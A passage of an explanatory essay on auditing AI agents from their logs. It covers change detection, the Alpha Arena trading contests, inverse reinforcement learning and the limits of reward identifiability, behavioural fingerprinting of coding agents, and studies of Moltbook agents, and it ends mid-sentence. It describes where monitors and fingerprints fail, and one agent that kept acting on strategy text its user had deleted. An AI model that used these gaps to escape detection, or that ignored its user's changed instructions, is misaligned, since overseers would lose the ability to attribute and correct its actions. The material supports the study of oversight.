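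In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to detect such a change. The auditor keeps a running total of each decision's log-likelihood ratio for the new policy against the old, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. A limit of ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 decisions on average. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% then takes roughly 1,800 decisions after the change. If the operator edits the prompt every few hundred decisions and each edit has an effect this small, the next edit will usually come before the auditor has detected the last one.

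Larger policy changes take fewer observations to detect, and a single line in a prompt can cause one. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) added a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points. However, the date of an edit is an unreliable guide to when the policy changed. One of Barton and colleagues' agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its user had already deleted, and was still citing the text three weeks later.

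### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 Nof1, an American AI lab, started Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on the exchange Hyperliquid for 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. The models traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies, could bet on prices rising or falling, and could use leverage to take positions larger than their cash would buy. Every two to three minutes the software sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account. All six models got the same instructions and no news. Anyone could check the trades on the exchange's blockchain.

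The table sets the final returns beside habits that Nof1 described while the season was still running, partly from trial runs before the launch.

| Model | Return | Habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | Largest positions, closest exit points |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | Distant exit points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | Rarely bet on falling prices |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | Often bet on falling prices, held positions longest |
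| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | Often bet on falling prices, traded most |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | Often bet on falling prices, reported the least confidence |

Each model made about 10,000 decisions, but most were to change nothing. Claude held one bitcoin position through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, and an auditor who counted those as 443 separate pieces of evidence would be badly misled. The models completed far fewer trades. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports 238 for Gemini and 38 for Claude. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, reports 43 for Qwen.

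A second contest, season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four parallel versions of the contest, and each model started each version with $10,000. One version had basic instructions, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results and one allowed maximum leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that all 32 together lost about a third of their money. Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans longer contests that include simple strategies, such as buying and holding, for comparison.

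### Skill, luck and returns

Seventeen days of returns contain almost no evidence about skill. Investors often measure skill by the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's yearly return above a safe interest rate, divided by how much that return typically varies from year to year. If returns are independent and roughly normal, they provide *S*²/2 nats of evidence a year for telling a strategy with Sharpe ratio *S* from one with no skill. A good trader might have a ratio of 1, which gives half a nat a year. At that rate, Wald's test would take over five years on average to reach 2.65 nats, and 17 days would supply about 0.02.

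On about 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money in the contest. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same six assets with similar leverage and frequency, and the random trading did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Qwen and DeepSeek then lost most of their gains, and Ross concluded that none of the six models had done better than random. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading arenas, and ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

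Longer tests have the same problem. Wang ran six language models through replays of three periods of the US stock market, each lasting most of a year, for a total of 91 runs. Changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points. Wang also estimated each run's *alpha*, the part of its return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles doesn't explain. The typical standard error was 7.2 points a year. With that error, an agent with a true alpha of three points a year would need about 23 years to show it at the usual level of significance. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha.

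*LiveTradeBench* (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that language-model agents do not trade at random, because delaying their actions made their results worse. But an agent can respond to the market without having much skill. In Wang's runs, each of the five models that traded actively showed a statistically clear preference for stocks with good news. The news score had a correlation of just 0.004 with how the stocks did over the following week, so this preference earned the models nothing.

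### Trading habits

An agent's habits show up sooner than its results because they don't depend on what prices do after the trade. Barton and colleagues say that agents' preferences among assets can be identified in a day, whereas results take weeks.

In Alpha Arena, Gemini averaged 14 completed trades a day and Claude 2.2. If trades arrived independently at steady rates, Wald's test could distinguish those two rates in less than half a day. Trades come in bursts, so it would take longer, but even with a tenth of the evidence it would take only a few days. Trade direction also distinguishes accounts quickly. Nof1 gave no percentages, but if one model bet on falling prices in 5% of its trades and another in 40%, five to eight independent trades would be enough on average. Claude took about three and a half days to complete eight trades. Position size and holding time could also help distinguish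 accounts, though Nof1 describes those differences only in words.

Ross suspects that the trading patterns reflect only each model's bias towards certain words in its output. That would matter to someone looking for market insight, but it makes little difference to an auditor, because such a bias is part of the agent's policy.

A more serious problem is that the first season had only one account per model. Gemini's 238 trades are enough to measure how often that account traded in those 17 days, but not how much a second Gemini account would have differed. Nof1 says the habits were consistent across its trial runs, but it also found that trivial changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour a great deal. Sina notes that the contest can't show whether a habit came from the model or from the risk rules in its instructions.

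Season 1.5 partly tests which habits last. In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falls, and Qwen was comfortable with high leverage, all much as in the first season. Trading frequency did not last. In the version of the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Qwen traded 1,418 times in two weeks, about 40 times its daily rate in the first season. The two reports may have counted trades somewhat differently, but that could hardly explain such a gap. An auditor who used Qwen's October trading rate to look for it in that contest would have ruled out the right account.

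## Inferring goals from actions

An agent's goal may be more stable than its trading habits, so an auditor who knew the goal could try to predict how the agent would act under new rules or in a different market. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with plain imitation. A program that imitates a driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, while IRL looks for the features of the driver's routes that explain such turns.

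### From actions to a reward function

The auditor first describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a list of states, such as "owns no shares", a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A *reward function* R gives a number for each action in each state. The agent tries to make the expected value of this total as large as possible:

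R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is today's reward and R₁ is tomorrow's. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. With γ = 0.5, each day of delay halves a reward's value.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the auditor estimates the agent's policy by counting how often it took each action in each state, then looks for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with the reward function and looks for the best policy. Most IRL algorithms guess a reward function, compute how an agent with that reward would act, compare the result with the log and adjust the guess. They repeat this until the computed behaviour is close to the logged behaviour.

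The auditor must also assume something about how well the agent chooses. The strictest assumption is that it always takes the best action. *Noisy rationality* assumes only that it takes better actions more often, according to a particular formula. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The probability that it takes action a is then

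π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. If there are two actions whose values differ by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any log if the agent always acts optimally. With zero reward, every action is equally good, so the logged actions are optimal. Assuming noisy rationality instead rules out this function for most logs, because an agent with zero reward everywhere would choose all its actions with equal probability.

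It does not rule out *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent is either in the market or out of it, and each day it can stay or switch. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 0 when the agent is out of the market and 4 when it is in.

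| Move | Holding reward | Added term | Buying reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Buy | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Hold | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| Sell | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The holding reward gives 1 for every day that the agent ends with shares. The buying reward gives 3 for a purchase, then subtracts 1 for each further day of holding and 4 for a sale. Buying and holding is the best policy under both rewards, although most people would call them very different goals. An agent that buys today and holds forever gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from the holding reward and 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2 from the buying reward, while an agent that never buys gets zero from both. Whether or not the agent owns shares, the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the other under both rewards, so a noisily rational agent would make the same mistakes equally often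 with either reward.

The added terms don't affect the agent's choice because they cancel over time. Today's term contains +γΦ(s₁), and tomorrow's, once discounted, contains −γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it does next.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward various kinds of unlimited data would leave undetermined. The policy of a noisily rational agent determines the reward up to potential shaping and the way an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, because its policy shows which action is best but not by how much. In the example, such an agent would never sell, whether the charge for selling was 4 or 4,000. An agent's mistakes are therefore useful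 evidence, because the rarer a mistake is, the more reward the agent would presumably have lost by making it.

Skalse and colleagues also show that an optimal agent's behavior places almost no constraint on the reward in states the agent never visits. An observer cannot infer from calm-market logs what an agent would be trying to achieve in a crash, just as an observer could not use those logs to tell agents A and C apart.

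This ambiguity is harmless when every remaining reward leads to the same answer to the auditor's question. Any of them is usually enough to predict what an optimal agent will do in the same market, but their predictions can differ in a new one. Suppose an agent places orders that fill half the time. A reward of 1 for placing an order and a reward of 2 for each order that fills both average 1 per order, so they fit the same log. If the fill rate rises to 90%, they average 1 and 1.8, and might make different actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, data from one environment place essentially no limit on the inferred reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ.

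### Recovering the reward from a second setting

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, identify what the auditor is missing. Their agent is a close relative of the noisily rational one: it maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. Its reward depends only on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

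R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. Here λ is the size of the bonus and T gives the transition probabilities. The number v(s) is the *value* of state s, meaning the total the agent can expect from there on. The policy contains no information about these values, so with *n* states the auditor is missing *n* numbers. The log does not separate what an action earns immediately from what the agent expects to gain later from the state it reaches.

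An algorithm that returns a single reward must use an extra rule to choose it. An early method by Ng and Russell picks the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy methods in effect set v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not look ahead. That would be a strange assumption for an agent building up a large position over several days.

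A second setting can supply the missing information. In the two-state example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the agent give more weight to future rewards. Under the holding reward, the best policy is still to buy and hold. Under the buying reward, the best policy is now to stay out, because the penalties for holding forever outweigh the reward for buying (3 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −6). An auditor who saw the agent's behaviour at both discount factors could tell which of the two rewards it had.

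Cao and colleagues prove a general version. An auditor who knows the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*. This means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both settings. The two-state example meets this condition. However, if the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

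*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the settings can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small number of experiments. An auditor who only reads logs depends on the right variation having already occurred. The four versions of Alpha Arena's second contest provide variation, but the theorem applies only if the reward is the same in both settings. The versions differed in their instructions or in what the models could see of their rivals, so the goals may have differed too.

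The auditor also needs to know the discount factors, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried many pairs of discount factors in a toy problem where two experts' policies were known. For every pair, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both policies, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. An auditor with the wrong pair would therefore get a unique answer that could easily be false.

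*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a newer condition that does not require a second setting. The auditor must know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Under the holding reward, a trading agent that owns shares and does nothing earns 1 a day, so doing nothing is not such a policy.

### Goals and planning errors

These results all assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that its mistakes follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from behaviour without that assumption. They write about human preferences, but their argument applies to any policy. They divide an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases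 and mistakes. The auditor observes π and wants to infer R.

Any reward fits the policy π, because a planner could ignore the reward and follow π regardless. The agent that buys and holds may have the goal of owning shares and plan well, or it may have the goal of avoiding shares and a planner that always picks the worst option. In every market, it would behave the same way in both cases, so the extra settings that Cao and colleagues rely on would not help tell them apart.

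Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's actions is not enough to identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations need hardly any more code than the policy itself. For instance, the agent may have no goal and just follow the policy, or it may get a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and care only about its next reward. A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program because it also has to specify which of the agent's habits are mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation.

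The point about reversal is hard to escape, but the claim that a realistic account must be longer is weaker. The shortest program that generates an agent's behaviour might contain a goal and a planner, in which case the absurd explanations, which have to generate the same policy, would be slightly longer. Program length also depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Even if the realistic account were shorter, an auditor would not want to base an accusation on a difference of a few characters of code.

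A better reply is to add assumptions from outside the log, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. For commercial software, some modest assumptions are reasonable, because a firm is unlikely to keep running an agent that consistently does the opposite of what the firm wants. Suppose the auditor assumes only that an agent takes the better of two actions more than half the time. If the agent buys on 73% of the days when it is out of the market, then buying must be worth more to it than waiting, which rules out every reward that makes waiting better. If the auditor also accepts the noisy-rationality formula, with β between 0.5 and 2, the difference in value must be between 0.5 and 2. The reward is then partially identified. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also looks for the set of feasible rewards when the demonstrator is not optimal.

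Even modest assumptions can fail when an agent's errors are systematic. Barton and colleagues' trading agents saw only a shortlist. An IRL program without access to that shortlist could easily infer a reward for owning one of the day's top three gainers, mistaking a limit on what the agents could see for a goal.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) presents IRL as a way to examine the reward functions that developers derive from human feedback when they train a model. Those functions are normally hard to interpret, even for the developers.

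*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as ordinary computer code, with an evolutionary search that looks for programs that explain an expert's traces. The team tested it on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. They report that the rewards were highly accurate and that agents trained on them performed well. An auditor could read such a program line by line, which is an advantage over a table of several thousand numbers. But the program would still be one of many rewards that fit the traces, and people might trust it more than they should because it is readable.

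The prompt also makes an agent's goals harder to infer. If an operator gives an agent different goals on different days, an auditor who pools the logs would infer a compromise that matches none of them. The inferred reward also might not apply to another customer's agent that runs on the same model.

### Sorting traders by inferred reward

In finance, researchers have used inferred rewards for a more modest purpose, sorting traders by strategy. In 2012 the engineer Steve Yang and several co-authors tested the idea in a simulated market for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, a University of Virginia dissertation that covers this work, reports more than 90% accuracy in distinguishing high-frequency trading from other strategies. Because the traders were simulated, the researchers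 knew each one's strategy and could run the simulation long enough to observe each policy completely.

Real markets offer neither advantage. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues used four weeks of E-mini order logs, which recorded each account's orders, changes, cancellations and trades to the millisecond. The paper, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission hosts, dates the data to October 2012, but the trading days it lists match the 2010 calendar and would include weekends in 2012.

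The researchers described the market with five measurements, each classed as low, normal or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. Four compared the volume of buy and sell orders at different price levels, and the fifth was the account's own holdings. They defined 22 actions, such as placing or cancelling an order in a particular price range.

They then compared two ways of inferring rewards. The linear method, based on Ng and Russell's, gives each state a reward and assumes that the trader always takes the same action in the same state. The Gaussian-process method gives a reward to each action in each state and assumes that similar states have similar rewards. It allows a trader to act differently in the same state, and treats the most frequent action there as the preferred one.

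For the main test, the team took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume and cut each account's log into 80 two-hour windows, four a day. They inferred a reward function from every window. For each pair of accounts, they trained a classifier on 60 windows and tested whether it could assign the other 20 to the right account. Guessing would be right half the time. The linear rewards gave 60.4% accuracy on average and the Gaussian-process rewards 96.5%. Even for the hardest pair, the Gaussian-process rewards gave 80%. (The paper's conclusion puts the improvement at 6%, which does not match these results.)

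The test was easier than it sounds because each window overlapped with another by an hour, and the researchers split the windows at random between training and testing. About three-quarters of the test windows therefore shared an hour of orders with a window that the classifier had probably seen in training. Training on the first two weeks and testing on the last two would have been fairer.

Yang and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with summary statistics. Andrei Kirilenko, a co-author, had earlier helped devise rules that sort accounts into six types, such as high-frequency traders and opportunistic traders, by their volume, their holdings and whether they mostly buy or sell. Under these rules, only 36% of about 120 busy accounts kept the same label throughout the four weeks.

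The real accounts had no true labels, so the researchers looked at plots of each account's daily volume and end-of-day position and judged which accounts were opportunistic traders. For the ten busiest accounts, classifications based on Gaussian-process rewards matched all of the researchers' judgments, while those based on linear rewards and those based on the summary rules each differed on one account. In a second group of ten, classifications based on either kind of reward matched every judgment, and those based on the summary rules again differed on one.

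This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the reward-based method is consistently better, because its advantage over the summary rules was one account in each group of ten. The measures used for the comparison, volume and end-of-day position, are also summary statistics themselves, so they were not an independent test. The researchers even used the summary rules to name the groups that the reward-based method had found.

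Sorting accounts is much easier than recovering their policies because it requires far less information. Telling two accounts apart takes one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), and picking one account out of ten takes about 3.3 bits. Specifying a policy that fixes one of 22 actions in each of 243 states takes about 1,080 bits. If two accounts behave differently in a few common states, a classifier can separate them without evidence about the other states.

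A classifier can also sort accounts accurately using a false reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd reward, for example, is 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes. It is useless for learning a trader's aims, but traders with different policies would get different rewards, so a classifier could tell them apart. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the inferred reward is what the trader wanted. Even perfect knowledge of an account's policy in the E-mini model would leave 243 numbers in the reward undetermined, by Cao and colleagues' count.

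In a simulation, the true strategy is known, so researchers can check whether they inferred it correctly. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 combat matches in which one side assaulted, flanked or fell back. They inferred rewards from the players' movements and could use those rewards to identify the strategy. The task was again to sort behavior into categories, in this case only three.

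Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, attempted the harder task of recovering the reward itself. They built a tiny market with three simple traders and one expert whose reward they had chosen. When the reward only counted the orders that the expert matched, all three methods they tried could learn it. When a non-linear formula also penalised large holdings, the linear method failed, but a Gaussian-process method and a neural network succeeded. The team could calculate exactly how each action would change the market, but on a real exchange an auditor has to estimate this from the log, and the other traders may change their behaviour in the meantime.

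Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could put inferred rewards into a simulator to see how trading strategies would interact in a stressed market. That would be far more useful than a label, but the rewards would have to hold in conditions the accounts may not have faced during those four weeks. Skalse and colleagues' results don't guarantee this. A regulator could test it by inferring rewards from quiet weeks and checking whether they predict what the same accounts did in a turbulent one.

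## Working out which model or person was acting

Telling traders apart takes far less information than recovering their goals, and the same is true of AI agents. An auditor who cannot determine an agent's goals may still be able to identify which model was running, or whether a person was acting instead. Auditors usually use a *behavioural fingerprint*, a statistical pattern in actions that helps to attribute them to a particular model or operator.

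### Building a fingerprint

An investigator starts with traces from known sources and converts each one into numerical features. Some features describe order, such as how often a coding agent runs tests straight after editing a file. Others describe timing, such as the gaps between posts, or style, such as the length of messages. The investigator then trains a classifier to match combinations of features to sources, and it labels each new trace with the known source that fits best.

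Evidence builds up as it did for the coin-tossing agents G and H. Suppose agent X runs tests after 80% of its edits and agent Y after 40%. A trace in which tests follow seven of ten edits is then only 4.7 times as likely under X as under Y. Because a single feature can give such weak evidence, real fingerprints combine dozens or hundreds of features.

How a classifier is tested matters as much as which features it uses. If the same tasks appear in training and testing, the classifier may recognise the task rather than the agent, much as Yang and colleagues' trader classifier could benefit from hours of orders that were already in its training data. A fair test should hold out whole tasks, codebases or periods, and include agents that were not in the training data.

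### Coding agents

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared public traces from ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. Each agent paired a language model with one of four harnesses. The study reduced the traces to sequences of basic actions, such as reading a file or running a test, then repeatedly merged the most common pair of neighbouring actions into a single new one. This produced a vocabulary of 192 procedures for comparing the agents. Some habits were obvious even in the basic actions. With Claude 4, for example, 60% of all transitions went from reading a file to reading again.

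A classifier assigned unseen traces to the right agent 85.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as "near 90%", but the paper describes no second test with a higher score, so the figure seems to have been rounded up. The paper lists ten agents, but its stated chance level of 11.1% is one in nine. The classifier most likely covered only nine agents, since the main results table also has nine and omits a small model that its developers had trained to imitate Claude 3.7.

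When Oderinwale held out whole tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, so the classifier was not relying on the tasks. It may have been relying on the harnesses, because six of the nine agents in the table shared one and the other three each used a harness that no other agent used. One of those three, Agentless, repeats a fixed 13-step routine, so the classifier could recognise it from that routine with little information about its model. If the classifier always identified those three correctly, it must have scored about 78% on the six agents that differed only in their model, which is still far above the 17% expected by chance.

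The classifier identified some models much less reliably than average, with F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An *F1 score* combines the share of an agent's traces that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that agent that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

An auditor who can set the tasks can do better. A customer who pays for a particular model, for example, may want to check that the provider is serving it. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a test for this called LIDAR and tried it on 24 models in three harnesses. The auditor gives the coding agent three small tasks, each in two versions. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the auditor records whether the agent retries at once or investigates. In another, a test contradicts the written instructions, so the agent has to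 choose which to follow.

Models can act differently even when fixing a simple bug. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, while MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests.

The six runs yield 272 measurements, which LIDAR compares with reference runs from each model in the same harness. It identified the right model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness, compared with 4% by chance. The best of three existing fingerprinting methods was right in 67% to 81% of cases.

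LIDAR did less well when the true model could be missing from the references. Wang and colleagues used 16 models as references, four others to tune a detector for unknown models, and another four for the final test. LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the samples from reference models and rejected or misnamed the rest. It also wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the samples from unknown models to a reference model. A provider that had switched to a new model without announcing it could therefore sometimes appear to be serving an old one.

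LIDAR would not help an auditor who only has a log, because it requires the auditor to choose the tasks and control the harness. The researchers also did not test it on unknown harnesses, on agents that switch models partway through a task, or on models trained to imitate another model.

Studying public code repositories is closer to what an outside auditor would do. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project, with a description and a message for each saved step, or *commit*. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, after deleting the names, links and signature lines that identify the agent.

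The weighted F1 score, which weights each agent by its number of pull requests, was 0.96. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so a program that always predicted "Codex" would score about 0.51. The macro F1 score, which counts all five agents equally, was 0.84. The classifier was nearly perfect on Codex and GitHub Copilot but scored only 0.78 on Cursor and 0.56 on Claude Code, the two agents with the fewest examples.

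Text identified the agent much better than code did. On a more evenly balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.89 and the code alone 0.59. Adding the code to all the other features did not help. Ghaleb notes that this reverses the pattern for human programmers, whose coding style usually identifies them best. For example, Codex writes very short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters, and 97% of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan". A log of payments or trades contains no such text, so these scores are probably a poor guide to how well an auditor could identify an agent from one.

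Ghaleb put the text-only classifier through several harder tests:

| Test | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Names, links and signatures left in | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Names, links and signatures removed | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Removed, on projects not used in training | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Removed, on later pull requests | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The averages don't show a large drop for Claude Code, from 0.72 with its signature to 0.45 without it. The data set had used that signature to label Claude Code's pull requests, so a classifier that used it would partly be relying on the labeling rule. On later pull requests the score fell to 0.43, which suggests that a fingerprint needs regular updating.

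Signatures can also distort features that look like pure behaviour. A signature takes up lines of its own, so 84% of Devin's commit messages seemed to run over several lines. After Ghaleb removed the signatures, only 28% did.

Ghaleb tested how the classifier handled new agents by leaving out each of the five in turn. Given one pull request from a known agent and one from the missing agent, the full version of the classifier rated the known agent's as more familiar 84% of the time on average. Ghaleb considers this good enough to flag a pull request for review but not to decide who wrote it.

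### Why the model does not reveal the policy

Even if a fingerprint correctly shows that an account runs on Claude, the auditor still doesn't know what the operator told the model to do. Agents A and C from the first section could run on the same model in the same harness and differ only in the one line of the prompt that makes C sell after a 10% fall.

A model fingerprint may reveal less about the operator as it gets better at identifying the model. To recognise a model on unseen tasks, the classifier has to rely on habits that persist across tasks, but the operator's instructions mostly affect behaviour that changes from task to task.

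Operators also control much more than the task. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that treats an agent's personality, model and guardrails as separate settings. In the traces Oderinwale studied, changing the harness altered an agent's behaviour about as much as changing the model's generation. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions of actions to 1 for no overlap, Claude 3.5 in one harness differed from Claude 3.5 in another by 0.53, while different generations within a model family differed by 0.52.

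### People and agents on Moltbook

When people use agents in their own work, it is difficult to tell which of them was acting. Ghaleb's classifier distinguished agents' pull requests from those labelled as human with an F1 score of 0.89. However, at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human contained explicit signs of AI help, such as a tool's signature. The labels recorded whose account submitted the change, and many developers submit an agent's work under their own name.

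The same difficulty arose on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Then the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that a security flaw let anyone post as any of them.

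Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents on the forum Moltbook made on their own from posts that people had prompted. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes an agent on a regular schedule. An agent would wake at intervals of at least four hours, read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, whereas a person would prompt it at irregular times.

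The study measures this with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours give a value of zero. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a value well above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Li labeled 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the other 29.9% undecided.

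Under these thresholds, an autonomous agent that sometimes wakes up and decides not to post may not count as autonomous. If an agent posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). One that posts half the times it wakes would score 0.71 and count as undecided, even if no person ever intervened. It would have to post more than 75% of the times it wakes to count as autonomous.

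Agents also have many reasons to act off schedule. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents that responds to Li, lists replies to mentions, technical limits on how often an agent can post, and laptops that shut down. It accepts that no person would post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week, but treats irregular timing as much weaker evidence that a person was acting. Even perfect regularity shows only that software sent the posts, since a person could have written them in advance.

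Two other studies support the point that irregular timing doesn't prove a person wrote the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of 100 of the busiest Moltbook accounts, yet most acted far too fast to be human. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures are not directly comparable with Li's because they include comments as well as posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the researchers scheduled their own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes but restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems, which would have made the timing less regular without anyone writing a post.

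### Testing the Moltbook result

Li acknowledges having no accounts of known authorship to check the method against. As an indirect check, Li compared timing with content, such as promotional language and phrases suggesting that someone had assigned a task. The two were essentially unrelated (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but the two would also be unrelated if timing had little to do with human influence.

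The study's main evidence therefore comes from a shutdown. A security breach took the forum offline on 31 January, and its operators reset every agent's login credentials before reopening it on 3 February. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

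But every agent needed a person to log it in again, including any that had been running without human input. The first accounts to return probably belonged to the owners who were paying most attention. Those owners may also have prompted their agents more often, but an early return does not show who wrote the posts.

The shutdown may also have made returning accounts look irregular. For example, an agent might post exactly every four hours, 20 times before a 44-hour shutdown and 20 times after it. The one long gap would raise its coefficient of variation to about 1.3, so the method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps under a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. If there was none, many returning accounts would have seemed irregular because they came back, and the main validation would be partly circular.

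The paper is also inconsistent about the shutdown. It gives the length as 44 hours, but the start and end times it lists are almost 68 hours apart. It says in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did. Li, who finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, warns that errors may remain.

These problems carry over to the six viral episodes whose origins Li traced:

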